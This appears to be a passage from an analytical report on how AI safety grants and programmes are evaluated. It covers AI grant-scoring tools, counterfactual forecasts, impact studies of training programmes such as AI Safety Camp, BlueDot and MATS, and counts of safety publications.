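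In June 2025, Manifund released Manival, a tool that uses AI models to score funding proposals. *Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) says the team spent only a couple of weeks on it and wanted to see whether it could "replicate our taste".

The user chooses the criteria, such as the project leaders' expertise or the strength of the theory of change. For each criterion, an AI search tool searches the web and returns a score with its reasoning. A language model then combines these into an overall evaluation. Because users choose the criteria, they can get different verdicts on the same proposal. Austin Chen, for instance, cares a lot about the quality of the team, while Nottingham wanted to consider what else the team could do with its time.

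Manival can also imitate a particular grantmaker. Nottingham gave the example of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked at Open Philanthropy, but warned that a simulation might differ from the person's real views. Nottingham expected the tool to be most useful for finding projects that deserve a closer look, and didn't want people to defer to its scores.

In the comments on Manifund's *Announcing Manival*, an early user describes choosing an applicant they knew and getting a surprisingly low score. Manival had deducted points because it had no information about the team's background, although plenty was available. A donor who didn't know the applicant would have had no obvious reason to doubt the score. The announcement gives no error rate, so it is unclear how common such mistakes were.

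In another exchange, about adverse selection, Manifund told a commenter that users could ask Manival to look for signs such as a grant that Open Philanthropy had declined to renew. A web search can show that grants stopped, but usually not why. The commenter suggested that people giving six figures or more also consult professional grantmakers, who may know the reason.

Unlike Open Philanthropy's predictions, Manival's scores don't refer to a particular event. If Manival rates a team highly and the project later fails, the rating could still have been fair. Manifund could test the tool by recording the scores of many proposals and later comparing the results of high-scoring and low-scoring projects, but the announcement reports no such test.

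### Is agreement with grantmakers a fair test?

A quicker option is to compare an AI tool's choices with grantmakers' past decisions. *Announcing Trace* (August 2026) mentions FundingBench, a newer Manifund project, but doesn't explain its design or give any scores. The name suggests a benchmark for funding decisions. Any benchmark needs correct answers to compare with, and for grants the easiest to collect are funders' own decisions.

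Stanford Impact Labs, a research funder outside AI safety, tested an AI system on its applications. The system compared proposals in a tournament, ranked all of them and explained why some were stronger than others. The funder's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* acknowledges that there is no objective standard for the "right" shortlist, so the funder tested the system against its own past decisions.

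This is a fair test of whether a tool can save a funder time. If the funder is happy with its choices and wants help with the first reading, frequent disagreement with those choices is a warning. The test would also catch simple errors like the missing information about a team, because the tool would reject applicants that an informed person had accepted.

Comparing a tool's recommendations with past grant decisions is a poor way to find out whether it chooses good projects, because some past grants were mistakes, such as the Long-Term Future Fund's grant for a video game. A tool that advised against the game would lose points for disagreeing with the fund. Experienced grantmakers also disagree with each other, so the result may depend on whose decisions the benchmark uses.

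A tool's high rate of agreement with reviewers can also be misleading when most applications are rejected. In the grantmaking.ai round that reportedly funded 33 of 581 applications, a tool that rejected every application would have agreed with the reviewers 94% of the time. A useful test would at least have the tool pick 33 applications and count how many of those were funded.

Tools that search the web have another unfair advantage when they are tested on old proposals, because they may find the announcement of the grant or later papers that show how the project went. A fair test has to limit the tool to what was known at the time, and even then the underlying model's training data may include information about the grant.

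Later success would be a better standard than the original decision, but not if success is measured by money raised, as in Manifund's calculation for Timaeus. Manifund does the same for Apollo Research, estimating that it raised about $20 million in 2026 and that the regrantors' early support therefore earned roughly a tenfold return. A benchmark based on money raised would reward a tool for predicting which groups later funders like.

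Open Philanthropy's old predictions would make a more informative test. Evaluators could have an AI tool answer the same 743 questions using only the information available when staff made their forecasts, and compare its Brier score with the staff's 0.217. This would still mostly test predictions about outputs, but the correct answers wouldn't all be funding decisions.

### Forecasting what a donation changes

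FutureSearch, which sells an AI forecasting tool, published forecasts in August 2026 for 18 AI safety proposals that were open to donors. The employee who wrote the post disclosed working there and said the results were free to read. FutureSearch has also received AI safety money. Good Ventures' *FutureSearch* records a $606,600 grant in March 2024, recommended by Open Philanthropy, for a benchmark of how well language models forecast geopolitical events. The grant gives FutureSearch no obvious reason to favour any of the 18 proposals, but the company has a commercial reason to present its forecasts as useful to donors.

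FutureSearch asks its tool to estimate what a donation causes. It compares three cases for each proposal, in which the donor gives nothing, part of the request or the full amount. Other donors may still step in if this one gives nothing. Asking how likely a project is to succeed if a donor supports it would not isolate the donation's effect, because careful donors support projects that look promising. A forecaster who treats the donation as a sign of quality will predict a higher chance of success even if the money makes no difference.

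For every proposal, the tool forecast whether a named outside actor would take a "costly", publicly documented action based on the project's new work by the end of 2028. For ControlAI, a campaign group, the action was members of parliament signing its statements. For Transluce, which builds tools for studying AI models, it was AI companies or government institutes documenting that they had used its tools in official tests. These forecasts are closer to predicting impact than forecasts about hiring are, because other people have to change what they do. But signing a statement probably demands less of a politician than building a test around a new tool demands of an institute, so the actions counted as "costly" involve very different levels of commitment.

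Some useful projects don't fit the question. FutureSearch left out community spaces such as Mox and efforts to raise public awareness such as the show *Doom Debates*, so a donor who used only these forecasts would not consider them.

The table shows six of the 18 proposals. The last column divides the gain by the amount requested.

| Proposal | Target outcome | Full request | Chance with $0 | Chance with full amount | Gain in points | Gain per $100,000 |
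|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 members of parliament from G7 countries other than the US back its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Abram Demski's theoretical research | two safety organisations or researchers adopt it | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 7.6 |
| AI Safety Camp | recognised safety organisations or researchers adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20 |
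| Transluce | two AI companies or safety institutes use its tools in official tests | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Timaeus | two unaffiliated safety organisations or researchers use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | two official government proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 1.8 |

ControlAI has the largest gain of all 18 proposals, three times that of AI Safety Camp. But it asked for 20 times as much money, so AI Safety Camp gains over six times as much per dollar. Neither comparison shows which is the better donation, because the outcomes differ in difficulty and value. By these figures, AI Safety Camp does more good per dollar if two adopted outputs are worth more than about 16% as much as 250 politicians' support. The forecast doesn't estimate their relative value, so a donor has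 to judge it. FutureSearch warns that the order of its table doesn't imply worthiness.

The gain also depends on where FutureSearch set the target. If ControlAI would reach 260 politicians without a donation and 500 with it, a target of 250 would show no gain, even though the donation nearly doubled the number reached. The Tarbell Center has a 78% chance of reaching its target without a donation, so its gain can't be more than 22 points. The gain might have been larger with a target of ten proceedings. For Timaeus, the small gain could mean that other donors will probably fund it anyway, which is plausible for a group that is now part of Resolution.

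Comparing different funding amounts for a single proposal is more useful, because the target stays the same. ControlAI gains 15 points from the first $250,000 and only 16 from the next $750,000. If the forecasts are right, a donor with $1 million has a reason to give ControlAI $250,000 and look elsewhere for the rest. AI Safety Camp gains 4 points from the first $20,000 and 6 from the next $30,000, which is the same gain per dollar.

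The tool made an average of 78 searches and read 39 web pages per proposal. In its published reasoning on Evitable, another campaign group, FutureSearch cites testimony by the group's founder to the Canadian parliament and a $100,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute. It also says the tool lowered the probabilities at every funding level because formal citations are hard to get. These facts help estimate how likely Evitable is to succeed, but they are much less useful for estimating how an extra $300,000 would change that likelihood, which is what a donor needs to know. FutureSearch also warns that its tool may give too little attention to red flags that hardly affect the chosen outcome. For example, a project could treat its staff badly and still be likely to reach its target.

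Nobody can score these forecasts yet, because a project could meet its target early but can't be counted as a failure until the end of 2028. The forecasts imply that about six of the 18 projects will reach their targets if the donor funds none of them, and eight or nine if the donor pays every request in full. Luck could easily change either number by two, so the final count would be weak evidence of whether donations had as much effect as FutureSearch predicted.

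Even in 2029, nobody will know what the same project would have done with a different amount of money. A funder with many applicants of similar quality could test the predicted gains by choosing which to support by lottery, then comparing how many in each group reached their targets. The funder would need far more than 18 proposals to detect gains of 10 points.

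## What do studies of training programmes show?

Evaluators have studied the field's training programmes more than its research because the results of training are easier to measure. Organisers know who took part, and anyone can check a few years later whether those people work on AI safety. There is no similar way to check how much risk a research paper removed. The programmes have also become expensive. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, estimates that they have received at least $70 million so far.

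It is as hard to know what would have happened without a training programme as it is without a grant. People apply to these programmes because they already care about risks from AI, and some of them would have entered the field anyway.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which started in 2018, puts people who are mostly new to the field into small teams that each work on a research project for a few weeks. Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, published an assessment of it in January 2024. They reasoned that such a short programme can't do much to make anyone permanently more productive, so its main contribution must be to bring in researchers who would otherwise never have joined the field.

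The study began with a survey of participants from every camp. Only 24 of the 249 participants replied, about 10%. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going.

People with strong feelings are the most likely to answer a survey, so Arb also traced 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which all met online. It found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. Holton and Yagudin then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

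The organisers proposed to spend $60,000 to $300,000 a year. With about 100 participants, that is $600 to $3,000 each. Dividing this by the share of participants who became researchers because of the camp gives the cost of one new researcher, and the answer depends heavily on which count one uses:

| Who counts as a new researcher | Count | Share | Cost at $600 a place | Cost at $3,000 a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
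| Everyone who first published after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| First-time authors without earlier research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| The same four respondents, if the camp converted nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% | $37,400 | $186,800 |

Holton and Yagudin considered 7.9% the most reasonable success rate and widened it to 5–10%, with 70% confidence. They calculated their headline cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher by dividing $600 by 5% and $3,000 by 10%. This pairs the cheapest camp with the lowest success rate and the most expensive camp with the highest, which makes the range look narrower than it is. The other two pairings, which they also report, give $6,000 and $60,000. Because the 7.9% is based on only eight people in a sample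 of 101, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15% through chance alone.

Suppose that half of the people counted in the 5–10% would have entered the field anyway. The headline cost doubles to between $24,000 and $60,000, and the full range becomes $12,000 to $120,000. Holton and Yagudin assumed that a funder could create a new researcher for about $40,000 or pay an existing one for a year for about $80,000, and they tentatively preferred the new researcher. If half would have entered anyway, each additional researcher also costs about $80,000. The new researcher may still be the better buy, since a career can last many years, but Holton and Yagudin point out that the funder gets the later research free only if a company, a university or a government takes over the salary.

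One half may not be a fair guess, because a publication record can show that someone was new to research but not whether they were about to start anyway. Holton and Yagudin list this among the study's possible problems. One former participant commented that they had just left their job when they joined the camp, which they called their start in alignment. They went on to another course, two rounds of MATS (a more selective research fellowship), and then a grant for independent research. Someone who had already left their job may well have entered the field without the camp. Each of these programmes could also count the same person as its own success.

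The camp's organisers commissioned the study from Arb for $10,000. Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp, and the study uses Leech as its example of a typical researcher among the respondents who called the camp pivotal. Holton and Yagudin disclosed these ties. They say that Holton investigated independently, although the directors and two organisers could comment on the report before publication. Holton had expected nearly every participant to be on the way into the field already, and wrote that he was surprised by how many owed their position to the camp. The published version includes the unflattering 1.6% figure and gives readers enough detail to redo the calculations, which is more protection against bias than most programmes offer.

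Another weakness of the survey is that participants themselves judged what they would have done without the camp. Someone who enjoyed the camp and now works in the field may sincerely overrate how much it helped them get the job. The figure of eight in 101 avoids this problem because it is based on outsiders' assessments of participants' careers, but the outsiders still had to guess the camp's effect.

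A head count also gives every researcher equal weight. Holton and Yagudin describe a typical case from each of their sources and name the person they consider most impactful in each. These are Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, among the survey respondents, and Alex Mallen of EleutherAI, among the eight people whose careers they had traced. If one or two people like this produce most of the value, the camp's worth depends on whether they needed the camp, and the average cost per head is nearly irrelevant. Arb didn't try to assess the quality of anyone's research because it thought such judgements too difficult.

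Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that comparing $40,000 for a new researcher with $80,000 for an existing one is a false equivalence, since researchers must be trained before anyone can fund them as existing researchers. He thought the field was shorter of people able to lead research projects than of money, and that Arb had ignored those who learned to lead projects at the camp. One of Arb's authors replied that they had treated effects they couldn't measure as negligible to keep the estimate conservative, and agreed that this effect deserved a follow-up. A camp organiser disliked the idea of a pipeline altogether, writing that participants arrive at every stage of their careers and that one person who had led a project the year before was now taking part in someone else's.

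Funders don't seem to have given the camp much money in response to the study. Kidd wrote in 2026 that he believed the camp had commissioned it because its fundraising was largely unsuccessful, and that programmes with plenty of money had less reason to pay for such a study. In August 2026 the camp was still asking donors for $50,000, the request that FutureSearch used in its forecasts. By contrast, Thomas-Walters reports that Kairos, which also runs talent programmes, had just raised $50 million with the help of what it called a "shallow retrospective" covering about 80 people.

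### Counting research years instead of people

Estimating how much research each person will do is one way to improve on a head count. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which runs its own training programmes, published models that make such estimates. They measure research in quality-adjusted research years. One of these is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, on a subject about as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). Work counts for less if it is done by less experienced people, on less relevant subjects, or further in the future.

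*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, by the Center for AI Safety, uses models to estimate how much research student programmes produce per $1 million. The estimates include 19 quality-adjusted research years for an undergraduate course, 140 for a university student group and 340 for research stipends. Companion models suggested that programmes for professionals "compare favorably" with simply paying a talented scientist or doctoral student. The models count only benefits to technical safety research, and the center meant them to support decisions, not determine them.

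In the comments on Arb's study, one of its authors tried to put AI Safety Camp on the same scale. The first attempt gave each new researcher a ten-year career and came out at 333 years per $1 million. A reader objected that the center's models discount the future by 20% a year and value a research engineer at a tenth of a research scientist. The author then revised the sum, assuming that half of the new researchers become scientists and ignoring the engineers:

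$1 million ÷ $30,000 = 33 new researchers

33 × 4.5 discounted years each = 150 years

150 × ½ = 75 quality-adjusted research years

If each year of a career counts for 20% less than the year before, ten years count as 4.5. The second year counts as 0.8 of a year, the third as 0.64 and the tenth as 0.13. The author added that a three-year delay before people start work would halve that total.

This estimate depends most on the weight given to each kind of researcher. The camp would produce 150 years per $1 million if all 33 became scientists, but only 15 if they all became engineers. Arb's observations of the camp don't determine that weight. Many safety experiments depend on good engineering, and a funder who valued an engineer at half a scientist could easily reverse a ranking of programmes.

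Readers also had trouble tracing where such weights came from. One commenter on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* searched the public code for the tenfold difference between a scientist and a doctoral student, but every ability setting they could find was equal to one. The commenter could check this because the center had published its code.

The highest figures in the models should make a donor cautious. A social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, cost $5,200 and was credited with 150 research years, or 29,000 per $1 million. An evening event can change somebody's career, but when it is this cheap, a small overestimate of how many people it influenced, multiplied by years of future work, makes it look hundreds of times better than a course. Research years per $1 million are useful for seeing what a claim about a programme would require, but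 much less useful for choosing between programmes that work in different ways.

### BlueDot Impact's estimate of who would have come anyway

BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, published its own estimate of how many participants in its 2022 course would have entered the field without the course. *2022 AI alignment course impact* compares what participants were doing when they were accepted with what they were doing in 2024. BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers. Staff estimated from CVs and application forms that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. They later searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of safety work.

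By 2024, 123 people who had taken BlueDot's course were working more or less full-time on AI safety, an increase of 105. BlueDot's staff used the career plans participants had given in 2022 and their answers to a 2024 survey to estimate that 20 of those 105 would not have been in the field without the course. They thought the course had helped the other 85 find good opportunities or do better work.

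The course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That is £1,400 per additional person in the field if all 105 are counted, or £7,500 if only 20 are. BlueDot's own figures therefore imply that four in five of its apparent converts would have come anyway. This discount is larger than the one half tried above for AI Safety Camp, though the two aren't directly comparable because Arb had already removed the people with research experience. Applying BlueDot's ratio to all 21 of the camp's first-time authors would leave four converts, or 4% of participants, slightly below Arb's range.

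The 85 others still matter if the course brought them into the field sooner. If it saved each of them six months, that adds about 43 years of work. If each of the 20 converts works for ten years, they add 200. With the Center for AI Safety's discount of 20% a year, the converts' 200 years shrink to about 90, while the time saved comes early and keeps most of its value. Someone who expects very dangerous AI within a few years therefore has reason to care about bringing people in sooner almost as much as about converting them.

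BlueDot looked up its students online, and could also have looked up the 108 applicants who received no offer. If many of those applicants had also entered the field by 2024, the estimate of 20 would look too high. BlueDot has since grown much larger and raised $35 million, but Thomas-Walters found its current headline claim harder to assess than the old one. BlueDot states that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, without defining such a role or saying how many graduates the percentage is based on.

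Other programmes vary in how much they explain their results. LASR Labs, a research programme, advertises in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship reports in a donation appeal that 58 of its 83 alumni, or 70%, reached its target. Neither had published an impact report when Thomas-Walters checked. She found that MATS and ARENA, which trains engineers for alignment work, do publish reports, with more modest figures and stated limitations. Programmes that publish their methods seem to report lower figures, which is a reason to discount the higher figures reported without a method.

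### What MATS knows about its alumni

MATS, which pairs its fellows with experienced researchers, has more published evidence than any other programme, but nearly all of it comes from MATS itself. In the first half of 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Richards, who summarised the results for MATS, reports that 78% of them were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. One person (1.4%) described their work as making AI more capable.

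MATS alumni who have left the field may be less likely to answer the survey. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply work on it, to 90%, if all of them do. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range. MATS could have narrowed it by looking up the half who didn't reply online, as BlueDot did with its students.

MATS also reports that 78% of survey respondents said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Thomas-Walters criticises MATS for combining these two answers, which cover very different beliefs. A respondent who thinks there was a one-in-four chance that the paper would not have appeared can honestly tick "possibly". The answers about speed are more precise and more modest, with 10% saying MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and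 14% by one to six months.

Thomas-Walters thinks the most important result in the report is that 30% of the alumni who answered said they would have taken part without any stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and presenting this as the effect of its training.

"Working on AI safety" can also cover very different situations. MATS offers some fellows an extension after the main programme, and 36 people took part in spring 2024. MATS reports that within five months of finishing, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. About two people (6%) had joined a technical safety organisation, a third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate, and 17% had not found a job. Independent researchers often live on grants, so a funder that pays for training may also have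 to fund the research that follows.

MATS collected 123 responses to its survey in the third quarter of 2025. The results appear in an online analysis of selection at MATS (2026), on a website that names neither an author nor a publisher. The analysis draws on application forms, mentors' private ratings and references from several intakes, and makes recommendations for the next one. Only someone at MATS, or someone MATS had given its data to, could have written it. It is best read as an internal working document, with unusually good data but without the checking that a signed report would get.

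Some of its alumni figures can't be right as labelled. For the 106 respondents whose applications the author could match, the table of outcomes implies that about 95% were at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), which would put at least 81 people in both groups. The text beneath the table gives a much lower range for safety organisations, 50–80% or more. The employment figures are unusable until someone explains the categories. The publication figures are more believable. About 77% of respondents from the older cohorts had published something since MATS, compared with 36% from the two most recent cohorts, who had had less time.

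The page also misdescribes its results on how the programme helps. According to the text, alumni named connections and a stronger résumé most often and skills less often. But in the table, greater research or technical skill comes first, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. The mix of benefits matters more than their order, because a fellow who learns to do better research adds something to the field, while one who mainly gains a better résumé may get a job that would otherwise have gone to somebody just as good.

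MATS warns on its survey page that the respondents chose to take part and that the most successful alumni probably replied more often. It advises readers to treat the results as an upper limit on the programme's impact.

Individual success stories are also evidence, but several programmes can claim the same one. Kidd quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, as saying that it "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". If that is right, this one case may be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements. But AI Safety Camp's organisers list two founders of Apollo and four of its employees among their alumni, and Manifund presents its early grant to Apollo as one of its best. All three may have been necessary, in which case each can truthfully say that Apollo needed it, but a donor who adds up their claims will count Apollo three times. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analyses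 a dataset of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and reports that over 10% went on to another fellowship, so overlapping claims are probably common.

### Comparing the accepted with the nearly accepted

Better evidence would come from comparing people who barely got into a programme with people who narrowly missed. If the two groups were about equally promising when they applied, a difference between them a year or two later is probably due to the programme. Economists call the formal version a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a jump in outcomes at the admission cutoff in applicants' scores.

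Thomas-Walters looked for comparison groups in the published materials of 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, ARENA and AI Safety Camp, and found none of any kind. Two programmes gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had stated before a cohort began how it would measure success. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes, although she offers to help design the studies she recommends.

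MATS already holds most of the data it would need to compare its fellows with unsuccessful applicants. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort. It made around 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. The selection analysis contains 31 studies, but the findings it lists include no follow-up of the people MATS rejected. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, for example, uses a tracker that records papers and citations for 584 entries from five cohorts, all for fellows. Adding the unsuccessful applicants to that tracker would have produced the comparison.

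The analysis also suggests that applicants near the cutoff are hard to tell apart. Depending on the cohort, what MATS knew from an application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated its fellows. Scores on a coding test helped people get in but had almost no relation to the mentors' ratings. Thomas-Walters cites similar evidence from a senior researcher who looked back at first impressions of 60 junior researchers. One of the two who turned out best had initially seemed below average.

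The main obstacle is sample size. If MATS compared the 63 people on its waiting list with the 63 it only just admitted, and about half of them ended up working in AI safety, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least 25 percentage points or so. Combining five cohorts of that size would lower this to about 11 points. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data, as Thomas-Walters suggests. Many rejected applicants also apply again or join a different fellowship, so the comparison would measure the benefit of a place at MATS over the next best option, which may be much smaller than its benefit over no programme at all.

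Someone who has worked on selection for ML4Good, which runs short training camps, objected that a study of people near the cutoff would never include the strongest participants. The commenter wrote that the best three in a cohort often achieve more than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters answered a similar point by saying that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may change less for them. Both can be right. A funder could use a near-miss study to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not to judge whether the programme should exist.

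Even a clear difference between the two groups would not show that the field had grown, because a safety organisation that hires a fellow might otherwise have hired someone equally good. Thomas-Walters found no programme with published evidence on this, and it may matter more each year. She cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 alone, in a field that seems to lack experienced mentors and managers more than beginners. A commenter added that employers may still gain, because a programme's selection saves them the work of screening applicants. Asking hiring managers whom they would have chosen instead, and how long the search would have taken, would give at least a rough measure of both effects.

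Kidd defended MATS on other grounds. He wrote that its main goal is to get strong people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that the mentors, who volunteer their time, choose the fellows themselves. He therefore opposed a suggestion to admit one cohort partly by lottery, since a few badly matched fellows could waste the best mentors' time when the field may have only a few years. This is a fair argument against a lottery but, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, not against finding out what happened to people MATS has already turned down. She also noted that the time until someone's first job in the field is easy to observe, so a near-miss study could directly test whether MATS shortens it.

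Kidd also disclosed that Coefficient Giving had conducted several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. He suspected that Coefficient Giving's staff might judge such programmes better than an outside evaluator with no background in AI safety. He may be right, but a funder that has already backed a programme isn't a disinterested judge of it, and other donors can't learn from reports they haven't seen.

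The audit has had one visible effect so far. ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application, and listed which of the audit's criteria the assessment met. ML4Good says it reported a response rate and the full cost per outcome, and tried to estimate results for alumni who didn't reply. The assessment has no comparison group yet, but ML4Good says it aims to include one for its next cohort.

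## What do publications, citations and adoption reveal about the research?

Nobody can directly measure the harm that research prevents, so evaluators instead count papers, look at how often other researchers cite them or how highly experts rate them, and check whether AI companies or governments use the results.

### Counting papers

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO uses a machine-learning classifier to pick out work on AI safety from its database of more than 280 million scholarly articles. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. They then wrote 83 rules, mostly about keywords and dates, to imitate those judgements, and trained the classifier on articles that the rules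 had labelled.

ETO's latest figures, in *AI safety*, cover articles from 2019 to 2024. They include 11,829 articles with at least one author at an American organisation, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 6,772 articles, or 12%. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%. The figures leave out articles published only in Chinese, so they probably understate China's share.

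Many articles on the list may be there by mistake. In ETO's tests, 73% of the articles that the classifier picked were safety research, and it found 80% of the safety articles. At those rates, about 15,000 of the 56,000 articles don't belong on the list and about 10,000 others are missing. The two errors partly cancel out in the total, but the share of articles included by mistake is probably larger than in the tests. Staff tested the classifier on articles they had chosen as possibly related to safety, while the full database contains far more unrelated articles that it could pick by mistake.

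Changes in ETO's data can also look like changes in the research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000 articles, roughly 2% of all AI research. American authors contributed to 30% of them, or about 13,500. The latest edition covers 2019 to 2024 and shows fewer American articles, even though American researchers published much more in 2024 than in 2018. This is probably because ETO now identifies authors' employers differently, since its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on affiliations.

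### What counts as a safety paper?

ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do what they are meant to in real-world conditions, with few harmful side effects. This definition is deliberately broad, covering explainability, unwanted bias and the reliability of ordinary AI products as well as alignment. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* names algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable clusters of safety articles. Even with a written definition, a second group of researchers who independently classified 256 of the articles agreed with the first group only 75% of the time.

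Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* used a much narrower definition in 2020. It included only papers motivated by concern about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, and left out papers that researchers would probably have written without that concern.

The two definitions give very different totals. For 2019, Riedel and Deibel counted 92 technical papers, excluding blog posts. ETO doesn't give a figure for that year, but its total and growth rate imply about 4,000 articles, more than 40 times as many. Riedel and Deibel certainly missed some papers by researchers outside the main safety organisations, but they would have had to miss thousands to explain the gap.

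*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a third definition. The project used a language model to classify every paper accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, based on its title and abstract. It counts work on misalignment and advanced AI as safety research, and puts fairness and the explanation of ordinary AI products in separate categories. The table shows how the three definitions would probably classify some invented papers.

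| Subject of the paper | ETO | Riedel and Deibel | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial bias in a program that approves loans | safety | not safety | ethics and fairness |
| Road signs that confuse a self-driving car | safety | not safety | probably reliability |
| How governments should regulate advanced AI | usually not safety | safety | safety |
| How to detect an AI model that deceives its developers | safety | safety | safety |

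The conference project found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794, or 4.2%. The annual number rose from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 figures don't yet include one of the three conferences. Safety papers made up 8.3% of the papers counted for 2026. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a separate literature review, also found growth since 2016 and suggests that the spread of deep learning is part of the reason.

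Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, applied a similar definition to ten conferences and found that safety papers made up 6.4% of those accepted in 2025, compared with 6.1% for the same year in the conference project. This suggests that language models can apply a narrow definition fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that the definition is the right one.

Silva wanted to show what such a definition leaves out. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. The method partly explains this result, because each paper could belong to only one category and discrimination counted as ethics. Silva chose that boundary because AI companies and governments use much the same one. ETO's definition would have counted research on racial bias in AI models as safety research.

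### Comparing organisations by their papers

Riedel and Deibel built their database partly to help donors compare organisations. They tried to find every formal paper on AI safety from 17 organisations between 2016 and 2020, about 360 in all. If several organisations had supported a paper, Riedel and Deibel divided the credit for it and its citations equally among them. For example, two organisations that supported a paper with 30 citations would each get half a paper and 15 citations.

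Riedel and Deibel warned that the drawbacks of judging research this way are "massive". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had stopped publishing most of its work by default, so its count was low regardless of what it had learned. AI Impacts put much of its research on a wiki and a blog, which the main comparison left out. Technical papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the fall, so they decided not to compare how each organisation's output had changed over time.

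The conference project shows how much a ranking can depend on the rules for assigning credit. MATS comes first with 48 papers and Google DeepMind third with 42. But a fellowship like MATS can get the main credit for a paper that mentions it only in the acknowledgements, while a company gets the main credit only if its own researchers led the work. Counting every paper with at least one author from the organisation gives Google DeepMind 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

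The project also searched the papers for the names of funders. Authors thank Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, or 5% of the total, and the Long-Term Future Fund in 10. The second count is a poor measure of how many of the fund's hundreds of grants succeeded, because many of them paid for training, videos or living costs, and a researcher may publish in a blog post or at a small workshop, which the project doesn't cover.

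Much safety research takes place outside the organisations that most trackers follow. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the project's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available had such a link. The project probably missed some links, but not enough to explain such a large fall in the share. Researchers without this funding now account for most of the growth in conference papers.

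Companies also publish a substantial part of the research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025, and divided credit for each paper among its authors. The universities it covered had the equivalent of 438 papers on safety and reliability, and the companies had 255. Safety made up 20% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 14% of the universities'. The companies' work was mostly on alignment and testing, with little on the risks that appear after people start using a model.

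### The Shallow Review

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third edition of Arb Research's annual survey, is more useful for finding out what researchers are working on. It covers the year to 30 November 2025 and organises about 800 links by research agenda (a group of projects with similar aims or methods). Each entry summarises the agenda and lists its outputs. The website version adds the theory of change, some of the people involved and an estimate of full-time staff. The review also lists agendas that researchers have abandoned, which a count of papers would not show.

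The review finds some work that conference counts miss. One example is control, the study of how to get useful work safely from an AI system that may be trying to cause harm. The review lists 22 outputs on control in one year, while the conference project found only nine papers in eight years. Part of the difference may come from classification, because the conference project has a separate category for monitoring.

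Arb spent about two hours on each entry in its review and says the people who wrote it aren't specialists in most of the subjects. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose research appears in the review, reported that the titles of all three of its listed outputs were invented, although the links were correct, and that a listed critique of its work didn't seem to exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had made them up. Arb says its staff wrote the review themselves and that it disclosed how they used language models. Entries are therefore worth checking against their links before relying on them. Coefficient Giving paid for the review and also funds many of the groups in it, but the review doesn't rank the groups.

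### Citations and ratings

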